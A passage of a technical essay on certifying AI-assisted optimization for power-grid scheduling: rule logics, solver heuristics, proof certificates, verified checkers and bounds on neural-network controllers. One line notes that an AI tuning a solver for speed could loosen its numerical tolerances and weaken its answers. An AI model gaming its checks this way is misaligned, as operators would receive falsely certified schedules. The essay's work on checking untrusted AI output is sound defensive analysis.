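| Type of rule | MIP | Model checker | On a national grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | If the schedule repeats, or by replanning | Yes, for small models | MIP with replanning |
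| Probabilities at every branch | Over a list of scenarios | Yes, for small models | Neither in full |
| Harm relative to doing nothing | Over a list of scenarios | Two linked copies of a small model | MIP for loose limits, probably neither at 1 in 10,000 |
| Comparison of several runs | For a short list of cases | One copy of a small model per run | Neither in general |

A MIP has a finite number of variables, so it cannot have separate variables for every hour of an endless schedule. Raman and colleagues instead require the schedule to return to an earlier state, after which it can repeat forever. For example, a weekly schedule can repeat if every plant ends the week in the state it started in. They can also replan at every step, keeping enough of the past to check the rule. If every new plan is feasible, the endless sequence follows the rule, but the next plan is not guaranteed to be feasible.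 Their proof also assumes exact forecasts of outside disturbances.

Model checkers can handle unlimited time directly if the number of states is small. With a three-hour minimum run, each plant has four possible states (off, or in its first, second or a later hour of running). Three plants therefore have 64 combined states, but a hundred have about 10^60, even before the model includes demand. Model checkers can merge similar states, but here they would have to merge nearly all of them. For signals in continuous time, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) note in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that checking STL rules is generally undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case.

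Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses rules about probabilities at each point where the future can branch, such as "whenever reserve is low, there must be at least a 99 per cent chance of restoring it within two hours". A chance constraint on the whole day is weaker. If reserve runs low on 1 per cent of days and the operator fails to restore it on half of those, the overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent. That meets a 1 per cent limit, even though the chance of recovery from low reserve is only 50 per cent.

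To check the PCTL rule, a model checker works backwards from the deadline. If a backup plant starts successfully with probability 0.9 in each hour, the chance of success is 0.9 with one hour left and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 with two. A MIP that followed every future separately would become too large, since three outcomes per hour give 282 billion paths in a day. Merging paths that reach the same state avoids this, and for a small model a linear program can then find the highest achievable probability. Operations research therefore already has part of this method, but neither operations research nor model checking can list all the states of a large grid.

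### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple treats counterfactual questions, like the one in ARIA's sample specification, as an addition to the modelling language because they compare two versions of events with the same unknowns.

Failure rates alone cannot show whether the AI's schedule causes harm. Suppose a customer loses power in 2 per cent of hours under the AI's schedule and in 2 per cent under the old one. If the same storms cause both sets of outages, the AI does this customer no harm. If the outages never coincide, the AI causes harm in 2 per cent of hours. Records of either schedule alone fit both cases, so distinguishing them requires a causal model of which outages would have happened anyway.

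The optimization is less of an obstacle. The do-nothing baseline involves no choices, so a planner can simulate it in advance for each scenario and treat the results as data. The MIP then needs one 0/1 variable per scenario, equal to 1 if the schedule cuts off anyone the baseline would have supplied, and a limit on the sum of these variables. This has the same form as a chance constraint over samples.

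Choosing the baseline is harder. In the three-plant problem, all the plants start switched off, so doing nothing would black out the whole city. Compared with that, a schedule that supplied half the city would harm nobody, nor would one that left out the hospital. A grid operator would need a more demanding baseline, such as the existing schedule, and that choice changes what counts as harm.

### Comparing one run with another

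The broadest class, called hyperproperties, contains rules that no single run can break. An operator might require that a 1 MW change in the demand forecast never changes more than one switch. At 160 MW, the cheapest plan uses A and C. At 161 MW, it uses A and B, because A and C can no longer meet demand. This changes two switches and breaks the rule, although each plan looks sensible on its own.

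For a few forecasts, the operator can solve each case and compare the answers. Proving the rule for every pair of forecasts is much harder because the program must contain two schedules and guarantee that each is optimal for its own forecast, which puts one optimization problem inside another. A model checker would need a copy of the system for each run, so a system with 64 states would grow to 4,096 for two runs and 262,144 for three.

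Day-ahead planners probably have little use for most of these rules. They make a new plan every day, so they can usually replace a rule about unlimited time with a condition on how the day ends, such as a minimum level in a reservoir. All of the British, Danish and Texan rules above have deadlines. PCTL matters more for a controller that acts without waiting for a person, since it has to recover from whatever state it reaches. A regulator could use rules about harm to check whether a new controller has made some customers worse off. Market operators could use comparisons between runs to show that they treat identical offers alike.

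### From a spoken rule to a formula

Someone also has to turn the operator's words into logic, and Tumova and colleagues describe several ways to do it. Users can write in a restricted form of English, draw the task in a graphical tool, or give examples of good and bad behaviour from which software learns the rule. Language models have also made it popular to translate from unrestricted language, and some of that research offers guarantees that the translation is correct.

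A solver's guarantee cannot resolve ambiguity in a written rule. For example, "Whenever reserve falls below 20 MW, it must be restored within two hours" does not specify how long reserve must stay restored. A schedule in which reserve alternates between 30 and 15 MW every hour follows this rule as written, but breaks a version that requires restored reserve to last two hours. An AI could translate the rule into either version, and the solver would certify the resulting schedule in either case.

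Even "until" has two meanings in the research. Suppose plant C must run until plant B is on. Monir and colleagues allow C to stop in the hour B starts, but Bahari Kordabad and colleagues require C to still be running in that hour, so the plants overlap. The difference matters in one of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues' tests, in which vehicles must stay outside a zone until they register at a charging station. One station lies inside the zone, and under their definition no vehicle can ever use it.

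AI-written optimization models give some reason for caution here, since most errors in the consulting projects came from misunderstanding or misformulating the problem. Experts can also write the main grid rules by hand, because there are few of them and they stay in force for years. AI translation is more useful where rules are numerous and change often, as in supply contracts or delivery instructions.

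As with whole models, a solver can help catch mistakes by comparing two drafts of a formula. It searches for a schedule that satisfies one draft and breaks the other, such as the alternating reserve above. The operator then only has to decide whether that schedule is acceptable, which is easier than reading the logic. However, the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both drafts share.

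## AI that searches for solutions and rewrites models

If an AI mistranslates a rule, the operator can end up with a schedule certified against the wrong rule. Using AI to search for a schedule is less risky, because the constraints already exist and anyone can test a proposed schedule against them, whatever produced it.

Proofs work the same way. If an AI suggests a poor price for power, the bound on the cost of the three-plant schedule gets weaker but remains valid. An AI could also write the nine-line certificate for the £5,550 plan, and a sound checker would accept it only if every line followed. The search therefore doesn't need to be trusted, as long as a trusted program checks the result. ARIA's design relies on this principle.

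A solver makes many decisions, and AI can now make most of them. Some mistakes in these decisions only slow the solver down, but others change its answer.

| What the AI supplies | Worst effect of a mistake |
|---|---|
| The order in which the solver splits cases | A longer search |
| Solver settings | A longer search, or a weaker answer if the AI can loosen tolerances |
| A starting plan | A longer search |
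| A finished plan from a heuristic | An expensive plan, with no bound to reveal it |
| Variables to fix before the search | A proof that covers only some of the plans |
| Extra constraints or deductions | A lost optimum, or a false claim that no plan exists |
| A rewritten model | A correct answer to a different problem |
| A proof checker | Acceptance of false proofs |

### Help that can only waste time

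In branch and bound, the solver chooses which switch to split on next. A poor choice makes the search tree bigger but leaves the proof valid, because "on" and "off" cover every plan whichever switch it picks. This made branching an early target for machine learning. Strong branching tries several splits and keeps the one that raises the dual bound most, which gives small trees but is slow at each step. From about 2016 researchers trained models to imitate it with less computation, and by 2019 they were using neural networks that treat a MIP as a graph of variables and constraints. Such models typically needed a lot of training data and expensive hardware.

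*LLM4Branch* (2026) has a language model write the branching rule as a short computer program. The system tests the program on sample problems and returns the results to the language model, which revises the program to improve it. It needed only eight training problems. Its rules did better than any other method that runs on an ordinary processor and were competitive with methods that need a graphics processor (GPU).

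Language models can also choose a solver's settings. *GRIMIP* (2026) collects features of the problem, partly from a 30-second trial run. A language model then selects the settings worth changing, proposes starting combinations and refines them over repeated runs. A bad combination usually only slows the solver. But the settings also include numerical tolerances and the gap at which the solver stops, so engineers should prevent an AI that is tuning for speed from changing those.

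Whether a predicted plan does harm depends on how the solver uses it. Suppose a model has learned that cheap plants usually run, and predicts that B will be on and C off. If the solver uses this as a starting plan, it begins with A and B at £5,800, continues searching, and still proves that A and C are optimal at £5,550. If it fixes C off to save time, it proves only that £5,800 is optimal among plans without C. That proof is valid, but an operator who mistakes it for a proof about all plans pays £250 more than necessary.

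Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model that predicts the whole-number and continuous variables together and passes its solution to a solver. On eight benchmarks it cut the primal gap by an average of 41 per cent compared with existing methods. The primal gap is the distance between the plan found and the best plan known, so a small gap does not prove that no better plan exists.

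The same limit applies to large neighbourhood search, a heuristic that keeps most of a plan fixed, improves the rest and then moves to another part. *Large Language Model-driven Large Neighborhood Search for Large-Scale MILP Problems* uses a language model to develop the rule for choosing which part to improve, and rules learned on small problems also worked on much larger ones. Anyone can check that the resulting plans are feasible, but the search gives no dual bound.

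AI faces strong competition from other methods for finding solutions. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten new best solutions that conventional local search found to open problems in MIPLIB, the standard library of test problems for MIP solvers. GAMS's *expanding the focus introducing the mipfeas benchmark* (2026), which compares how quickly solvers find good solutions to 233 MIPLIB problems, also points to rapid progress in heuristics that run on GPUs.

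### Deductions that can remove the best plan

Solvers save most of their time by ruling out plans, and mistakes in that step are more serious. For the three plants, the solver can deduce that at least two must run, so u + v + w ≥ 2. If AI-written code instead added u + v + w ≥ 3, which requires all three to run, the solver would return the £6,100 plan and wrongly report it as optimal.

*Agentic MIP Research* (2026) takes on this riskier task by having AI agents write plugins for SCIP that recognize patterns in a problem's constraints and use them to narrow the range of each variable. The agents test and debug the plugins on real problems, and the framework discards those that help too little or take too long to run. Their new methods solved five more problems from the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set.

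Testing catches many faulty deductions by showing that a solver missed a known optimum, but this test isn't available for problems with no known answer. Human programmers make such mistakes too, as the bugs in SCIP's code showed. In both cases, the remedy is for the plugin to log a reason for every deduction so that a separate program can check it. This makes a plugin harder to write, but it would let developers accept code from an agent without trusting the agent.

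### Algorithms written for a single problem

AI can also replace the general-purpose solver with an algorithm it designs. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested this on ordering stock, directing work through a network of queues, and choosing which products to offer. In the harder version of the test, the language model received only a description of the problem class and rough ranges for the numbers, and had to submit a finished algorithm before seeing any test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost all of them with a single untuned prompt.

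Those results cover only the cases tested. An ordering rule that does well on all of them may still do badly in an unusual week, and the algorithm gives no warning.

Other work asks the AI for a bound as well. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave open problems from four public libraries to GPT-6.2 Astra, one agent per problem, with instructions to design specialized algorithms and prove the best upper and lower bounds it could. The average run took 30 minutes. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the results for an initial series of five MIPLIB problems:

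| Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved optimal | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | Proved optimal | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | Proved optimal | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Better plan and better bound | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 minutes |

Bab3 is a vehicle routing problem with 393,800 variables. For bppc6-06, Gurobi had already found the best plan in 2019, in about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. Astra added the proof that no better plan exists, which heuristics do not provide.

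Rybin reports that Astra's answers combined heuristics, tree searches, mathematical arguments and calls to open-source linear programming solvers. The answers have no common format, so a checker written for one may not work on the next. In a few cases the optimal solution was already in the literature, and the agents had internet access.

In a larger 2026 project, LLM4MIP, Huang, Gao and colleagues report resolving 52 of 217 open MIPLIB problems using solvers with help from language models. *RPX* cites this total without explaining how the team confirmed each result. The confirmation method matters because "resolved" could mean anything from a certificate checked in exact arithmetic to a floating-point solver reporting a gap of zero.

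People can check results themselves when there are only a few. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) studies problems that involve ordering tasks on shared machines. While the authors were reviewing the manuscript, Claude Opus 5.5 derived new lower bounds for these problems. The authors then checked the proofs, wrote their own implementation of the bounds and validated it with two solvers. That much checking would be too slow for an operator who needs a new schedule every day.

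### A certificate for QPLIB 2096

An AI system called ZiYor helped produce a result that is much easier to check. QPLIB 2096 is a problem from a public library of quadratic programs, in which variables can be multiplied together. It has 300 yes/no variables, 6,900 linear constraints and 25 quadratic ones. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (Du, Yi and Shen, 2026) shows that these variables and constraints describe the simpler task of dividing 25 items into groups.

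Each pair of items has a cost, which falls due if the two are in different groups. Each pair also has a weight. For every group, the weights of all pairs with at least one member in the group may add up to at most 40,876. The proof that no division costs less than 7,025,720 has four steps:

1. List every set of one to six items, 245,505 in all. Only 14,981 meet the weight limit, and none of those has six items. Adding an item never reduces the total weight, so larger groups are impossible too.
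2. Separating every pair would cost 9,255,176. Each group saves the cost of the pairs inside it.
3. Give each item a price, so that no permitted group saves more than the combined price of its members. Every item belongs to exactly one group, so no division can save more than the 25 prices added together, which is 2,229,456.
4. Subtract that from 9,255,176 to get 7,025,720. The proposed division into six groups costs exactly this much.

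Airline crew planners use the same argument when they put a price on each flight. Here the prices give a lower bound equal to the solution's cost, so the proof needs no branching. The previous best public solution cost 7,064,664, about 0.6 per cent more.

The software that found the solution used a floating-point solver, but the checker does not. It rebuilds the grouping problem from the original file, lists the permitted groups again and tests the prices in whole-number arithmetic. The proof therefore also covers the step from the quadratic program to the grouping problem, where an AI could easily have changed the task by mistake. Nobody has formally verified the checker. The method also works only for small problems, since listing every permitted group would be infeasible for a grid with a thousand plants.

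### Checking a rewritten model

Du and colleagues proved by hand that their two versions of the problem are equivalent. *RPX* describes a program that does this kind of check automatically for mixed-integer linear programs. An AI agent can rewrite a model in any way, and a person or another AI supplies a certificate. The RPX checker then compares the two models without solving either.

The simplest test would be to require that both models allow exactly the same plans. That is too strict, because a good rewrite may remove plans that are never worth choosing. RPX instead requires a no-worse construction in each direction:

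> every feasible plan x of the old model converts into a feasible plan F(x) of the new one, with cost(F(x)) ≤ cost(x)
>
> every feasible plan y of the new model converts into a feasible plan G(y) of the old one, with cost(G(y)) ≤ cost(y)

The first line means that the new model's optimal cost is no higher than the old one's, and the second means that it is no lower, so the two costs are equal. G therefore turns an optimal plan for the new model into an optimal plan for the old one. If one model has no feasible plan, neither does the other.

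The example in *RPX* sends zero, one or two units of goods through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. With q for the quantity and switches a and b for the links, the old model is:

> minimize a + 2b − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b

An agent replaces both switches with a single switch z:

> minimize 3z − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2z

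An old plan converts to a new one with the same q, where z is 0 if q is 0 and 1 otherwise. If anything is delivered, both links had to be open, so the cost stays at 3 − 2q. If nothing is delivered, the new plan closes both links and costs no more than the old one. A new plan converts to an old one by setting both a and b equal to z. The old model allows an operator to open the second link and send nothing, which wastes 2. The new model excludes that plan but has the same optimum.

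For the three plants, an agent could remove plant A's switch and add £1,000 to the cost. B and C supply at most 140 MW, so A must supply at least 10 MW. A's output is at most 100u, so u must be at least 0.1, and since u is a whole number, it must be at least 1. The RPX rules cover each of these steps. Solvers make this kind of simplification during presolving, and SCIP's VIPR certificates leave it out.

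The checker handles most certificates with linear arithmetic, rounding and splitting into cases. Six more rules deal with conversions that would otherwise need too many cases. One splits a combined flow of goods back into separate deliveries. In the n5-3 shipping problem, an agent had merged shipments from the same source, which cut the number of variables from 2,550 to 850. The rule recovered a separate shipment for each destination, and the whole check took 8 milliseconds.

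Users have to trust 3,893 lines of code, which read the two models and the certificate, do the exact arithmetic, apply the checking rules and list everything to be checked. They do not have to trust the agent, its explanations, the solvers it used or the tools that wrote the certificate. The checker works out from the models which bounds, constraints and costs to test, so a certificate that omits any of them cannot pass.

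| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewritten MIPLIB models certified | 240 of 240 |
| Most variables in an original model | 1.43 million |
| Median time to read and check a certificate | 0.312 seconds |
| Longest time | 57.8 seconds |
| Deliberately invalid certificates rejected | 12,544 of 12,544 |
| Certificates paired with the wrong models rejected | 240 of 240 |

The 240 models cover a whole MIPLIB benchmark set, so the method works on large and varied problems. But the certificates were written after the rewritten models had been selected, so the perfect score shows that the rules are flexible enough to certify these rewrites, not how often an agent's first attempt is correct. The times also exclude writing the certificates.

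The guarantee applies to only one set of input values. Suppose an agent drops plant C's 60 MW limit. At a demand of 150 MW, the rewrite meets the criterion, because every plan in the new model converts into the £5,550 plan, which costs no more. At 165 MW it fails, because the new model's best plan costs £6,225 and the old model's costs £6,400. An operator would therefore need a new certificate for each day's forecast. In *FLARE* (2026), a language model writes a proof in the proof assistant Lean that covers every permitted input value. Such a proof would expose the missing limit, but only if the Lean versions of the models match the ones the operator runs.

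RPX also cannot check whether the original model was right, so a limit missing from the start will stay missing. The certificate does not show that the new model is faster to solve, either. The median rewrite had about 25 per cent fewer nonzero coefficients, but *RPX* reports no solving times, and smaller models are sometimes slower to solve, as one of Kurtz and Lin's robot tests showed.

### AI agents that build proof checkers

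Untrusted search is only as safe as its checker, and checkers have bugs. Wood and colleagues fooled the standard VIPR checker, but only by forging a certificate. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found soundness defects, which can let false proofs through, in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT solvers. Philipp also found defects in five solvers. Four could report that a problem had no solution when it did, and the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given.

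Philipp's remedy is to have AI agents build new checkers and prove them correct. A person decides what each checker should guarantee and reviews the formal specification. Agents write all the code and proofs, which no person reads. For most proof formats, the agents produce two checkers, one generated from a theory in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one written in the programming language Rust. Once reviewers approve a specification, the system prevents the agents implementing it from changing it.

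The checkers are fast despite being verified. The new checker for SAT proofs matched the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread and beat it on eight. The tool that verifies the Rust code relies on z3, one of the five solvers with defects, so the system also certifies z3's answers. In the test, it certified the answers to all 3,726 queries.

The surrounding tools were less secure than the checkers. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process let six kinds of problem through until Philipp fixed them. In another test, a checker with two lines of code swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The verification covered the checker's logic but not the message that users see.

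These checkers cover logical problems and some arithmetic, including Farkas proofs like the one showing that B and C cannot meet demand alone. They do not yet cover VIPR or RPX certificates. To get verified checking for unit commitment, an operator would need someone to extend the method. The RPX checker is a plausible place to start because it is small. A person would still have to confirm that the specification is correct.

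### What AI has made computable

Astra's results show that AI can solve individual problems that general-purpose solvers had failed to solve for years. They provide less evidence about routine planning, where an operator needs an answer every day and already has software that usually finds one. A 30-minute run would fit into the few hours available to clear an American day-ahead market, but the operator would also need time to check a proof written in an unfamiliar form.

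Improvements to general-purpose solvers are now smaller but reach every user. Hojny and colleagues report that SCIP 10.0 was about 2 per cent faster than SCIP 9.0 overall, and 8 per cent faster on problems that took at least 100 seconds. Such gains can add up. Over about twenty years to 2010, better algorithms made mixed-integer programming solvers roughly 55,000 times faster, even though the worst-case theory of these problems barely changed. Faster computers raised the total speedup to around 100 million times.

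In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes/no values for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It said that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially, like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. The new algorithms have a worst-case running time of 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n.

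That can still be an enormous number. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 2,400 variables it would need about 2^214 steps, more than any computer could carry out. So far, no one has reported a practical SAT or MIP solver that runs faster because of the refutation. Solvers already handle many large problems by exploiting their structure, which a worst-case result does not reflect.

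A result from November 2026 shows the same separation for linear programs. The simplex method, which many solvers use, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. OpenAI proved that for some regions, the number of steps in the shortest route between two corners grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest example has 10^(10^19) dimensions and solvers don't follow the textbook method. They slightly shift the constraints or costs as they run, and Huiberts and co-authors had already proved that a simplex method with shifted constraints runs in polynomial time.

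## Learned controllers that replace the solver

The search methods described so far return one plan at a time, so the operator has to rerun them whenever demand changes. A learned controller is a neural network, trained in advance, that turns each new demand figure into an order within milliseconds. To trust it, the operator needs a guarantee for every demand the network might receive, which means certifying a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) instead of a single plan.

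A guarantee for a range of demands can be as easy to prove as one for a single demand. Running A and C is optimal at 150 MW and at every other demand above 100 MW and up to 160 MW. Replacing the 150 with d, the demand in MW, in the nine-line certificate for the £5,550 plan proves this. With C on, every plan costs at least 45d − 1,200. With C off and B on, every plan costs at least 40d − 200. With both off, A cannot meet any demand above 100 MW. Below 200 MW, 45d − 1,200 is the lower of the two bounds, and A and C cost exactly that much. The multipliers stay the same, so one certificate covers the whole range.

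### Policies without AI

Operations research already has several ways to produce a policy. Parametric programming solves a problem for every value of an input at once and returns a table of answers:

| Demand d (MW) | Plants to run | Lowest cost (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 28 | C | 45d + 300 |
| Above 28, up to 100 | A | 20d + 1,000 |
| Above 100, up to 160 | A and C | 45d − 1,200 |
| Above 160, up to 180 | A and B | 40d − 200 |
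| Above 180, up to 240 | A, B and C | 45d − 800 |

An operator with this table doesn't need the solver again unless the costs or capacities change. But a real grid has thousands of separate demands, and the number of regions in such a table can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Affine decision rules keep the policy small by allowing only straight-line responses. In Bienstock and colleagues' work, for example, each power station responds to changes in wind by a fixed share. Such rules are easy to check. When A and B are both on, one possible rule is that A produces 100 MW and B produces the rest. B's output then rises in a straight line with demand, so if the rule is feasible at demands of 100 MW and 180 MW, it is feasible at every demand in between.

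The drawback is higher cost. Suppose all three plants are on and one straight-line rule has to cover every demand from 100 to 240 MW. Every plant must run at full output at 240 MW, so the rule has to raise C's output steadily from 0 to 60 MW as demand grows. When demand is 150 MW, C therefore produces 21 MW that B could have produced more cheaply, which wastes £107.

Model predictive control keeps the solver. At each step it plans several hours ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, and solves again with new data. MISO's look-ahead commitment works much the same way, rerunning every 15 minutes. University of Oxford's *AI for energy* describes a version that allows for uncertainty as the leading framework for automated decisions of this kind, but says large nonlinear grids make the problems too complex to solve efficiently. The Oxford project uses specially structured neural networks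 to turn these problems into convex programs, so the AI simplifies the problem and a solver still makes the decision.

### Networks that predict the solver's answer

Other researchers train a network to predict the plan itself. *Optimization Learning* (2025) calls these networks optimization proxies. They usually handle dispatch, in which the on/off decisions are already fixed and only the generators' output levels remain to be chosen. On/off decisions are harder to predict because the best plan can change abruptly with a small change in demand. As demand passes 160 MW, C's best output drops from 60 MW to zero, but a standard network's predictions change continuously, so it would blend the two plans when demand is near 160 MW.

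Even for dispatch, a raw prediction rarely satisfies every constraint. Suppose A and C are on, demand is 150 MW, and the network predicts 90 MW from A and 40 MW from C, which is 20 MW too little. DC3, a 2021 method by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, keeps some of the predicted values and calculates the others from the equations. It could keep C at 40 MW and calculate 110 MW for A, which is above A's limit. It would then correct the excess in small steps until A is within its limit. For nonconvex problems, these steps may fail to reach a feasible plan.

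*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses a repair that moves every plant the same fraction of the way towards its maximum output. This always balances supply and demand if the plants have enough capacity. A and C have 30 MW of spare capacity between them and must produce 20 MW more, so each moves two-thirds of the way, to 96.7 MW and 53.3 MW. The running cost is then £4,333, which is £83 more than the best plan.

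The operator would need a solver to find that £83. Instead, a second network predicts a price for power, and any price gives a valid lower bound on the running cost. At a predicted price of £44, A would earn £2,400 above its running cost and C would earn nothing, so no plan can have a running cost below 150 × £44 − £2,400 = £4,200. The gap between £4,333 and £4,200 is 3.2 per cent of the bound. If the operator's tolerance is 2 per cent, the software discards the prediction and calls an ordinary solver. Here the call was unnecessary, because the plan was within 2 per cent of the true optimum and only the price was poor. Because the bound is valid at any price, a poor price prediction can waste time but cannot make a bad plan pass the check.

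Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on three models of the European grid, using 240,000 demand patterns for each, enough to simulate 10,000 versions of one day hour by hour. The classical solver's times assume that the work divides perfectly among 24 processors, while the networks ran on one high-end GPU.

| Grid | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speed-up with a gap of at most 1% | Speed-up with a gap of at most 2% |
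|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1,783 times | 2,164 times |
| 2,869 buses | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 388 times | 1,799 times |
| 9,241 buses | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 925 times | 1,113 times |

The speed-ups include the time for calling the solver when a prediction fails the check. On the largest grid, the times imply that fewer than one prediction in 1,000 failed. Training took 28 to 70 minutes and needed no solved examples because the gap served as the training loss.

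The guarantee is looser than the gap of about 0.1 per cent that HIPPO reached on MISO's day-ahead problems. With a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, the speed-up on the smallest grid fell to about 2 for the networks in the table, which Klamkin and colleagues had trained to meet a 1 per cent target. Networks trained without a target reached a speed-up of 168. The model also uses DC power flow and treats line limits as soft, with a large penalty for overloads. A needless large overload would therefore widen the gap and trigger the solver, but a small one could stay within the tolerance and go uncorrected.

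The same check would work less well for unit commitment. Even the best price leaves a gap of 0.9 per cent for the three plants, so an operator with a tolerance of 0.5 per cent would have to call the solver every time, however good the networks were.

### Searching for a network's worst mistake

Engineers can try to prove a limit on a network's mistakes before it goes into service, instead of checking each answer. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single ReLU can run plants A and C perfectly by setting C's output to max(0, d − 100) while A supplies the rest.

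Training rarely finds the exact numbers. Suppose it produces c = max(0, 0.9d − 88) instead. At 150 MW, C produces 47 MW and A has to supply 103 MW, 3 MW above its limit. To find the worst case for any demand between 60 and 160 MW, a verifier can solve this mixed-integer program (MIP), in which z is the ReLU's input and s is a switch:

> maximize (d − c) − 100
>
> subject to 60 ≤ d ≤ 160 and z = 0.9d − 88
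>
> c ≥ 0, c ≥ z
>
> c ≤ 56s, c ≤ z + 34(1 − s)
>
> s is 0 or 1

The numbers 56 and −34 are the highest and lowest values z can take. The constraints force c to equal z when s = 1 and zero when s = 0, so s turns the ReLU on or off, as u does for plant A. The largest violation is 4 MW, at a demand of 160 MW, and a solver's dual bound proves that no demand in the range causes a larger one.

The tool that verifies the AI is thus an optimization solver, with the same strengths and weaknesses as before. For example, its bounds are still valid but looser if it stops early, and rounding errors remain a risk.

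*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of worst-case proof for neural networks that predict DC power-flow solutions. The networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs, and each customer's load could vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. On a 118-bus grid, the worst line overload among 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, but the proved worst case was 510.8 MW. The worst violation of a generator limit was 997.8 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. On a 57-bus grid, the paper proved that no line could be overloaded within that load range.

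These proofs took under five minutes on average on a laptop, including the time to tighten the limits on each ReLU's input. Proving how far a plan's cost could be from optimal was harder, because the program must contain the conditions for the best plan as well as the network. On grids of 162 and 300 buses, that proof did not finish within the three-hour limit. Venzke and colleagues also found that the worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, as in the example above. Engineers can therefore reduce them by training a network on a wider range than it will face in use.

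AC power flow makes the search for the worst case much harder because its equations are nonlinear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt that could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

Newer verifiers are faster because they calculate bounds layer by layer. The crudest version tracks only the range of each number. In the example, demand can be as high as 160 MW and C's output as low as zero, so A might have to supply 160 MW, a violation of 60 MW. That bound is valid but far too loose, because C's output is not zero when demand is 160 MW. A better version keeps a straight-line relation between the numbers. Since c is at least 0.9d − 88, A never supplies more than 0.1d + 88, which is at most 104 MW. This gives a violation of 4 MW, the exact answer, without branching. When such bounds are still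 too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, as branch and bound does.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use these bounds during training as well as afterwards. Their training program penalizes a network for its worst possible violation over the whole range of demands, and not only for violations in the training examples. They tested it on grids of 57 to 793 buses. On the largest grid, with a network that predicts the voltage at every bus, they obtained these results:

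| Limit | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proved bound | Proved bound with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator output | 0.76 | 4.66 | 3,820 |
| Line current | 0.08 | 2.12 | 38.33 |
| Voltage | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

On this scale, normal voltage is 1 and a unit of power is usually 100 MW, so the bound of 3,820 would mean a violation of 382,000 MW, 29 times the grid's total load. No generator would receive such an order. The bound is this high because the verifier's estimates were loose and its search stopped after five minutes. The new training therefore made the network easier to verify and may also have made it safer, but the results in the table don't separate the two effects.

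Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all the operating constraints for large networks of this kind. "Complete" means that they proved a bound for every type of limit, not that the network always stays within the limits. A voltage violation of 0.35 is seven times the typical allowance of 0.05, and they acknowledge that it may have to be reduced before operators could use the network widely. Violations in generator orders matter less, since software can cut the orders back to the plant's limit. The clearest success was on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that no line could be overloaded.

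The neural networks that predict voltages were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver. But on the 793-bus grid, the power delivered to individual customers under their predictions matched demand to only about 85 per cent on average, compared with about 90 per cent after ordinary training. A second design predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. It supplies every load exactly but is only 40 to 140 times faster than the solver, and the verifier cannot check its line flows because they are computed outside the neural network.

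Research on verification and research on grid optimization increasingly use the same tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes AC power-flow networks among its test problems. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) builds a verifier from branch and bound and nonlinear programming, and reports that the verifier is much faster than MIP-based verification on image-recognition networks. In the other direction, *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) uses neural-network verification methods to bound a power-flow problem that contains no neural network.

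### Certificates for a system that keeps moving

A controller could keep every order within its limits for hours and still slowly drain a battery that the grid will need later. One way to rule this out is to find a barrier function, a score for danger that is at or below zero at every permitted start and above zero in every unsafe state. If the system's dynamics never let the score rise above zero from a permitted start, the system can never become unsafe. A Lyapunov function proves stability in a similar way, by falling steadily until the system settles.

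When chance is involved, the score only has to fall on average, and it is then called a supermartingale. Suppose a learned controller manages a battery with 7 units of charge. Each hour the charge rises by one unit with probability 0.7 and falls by one with probability 0.3. Let the score be 2^(7 − x), where x is the charge. The score starts at 1, halves when the charge rises, doubles when it falls, and reaches 128 if the battery is empty. After one hour, the score averages 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95 times its old value.

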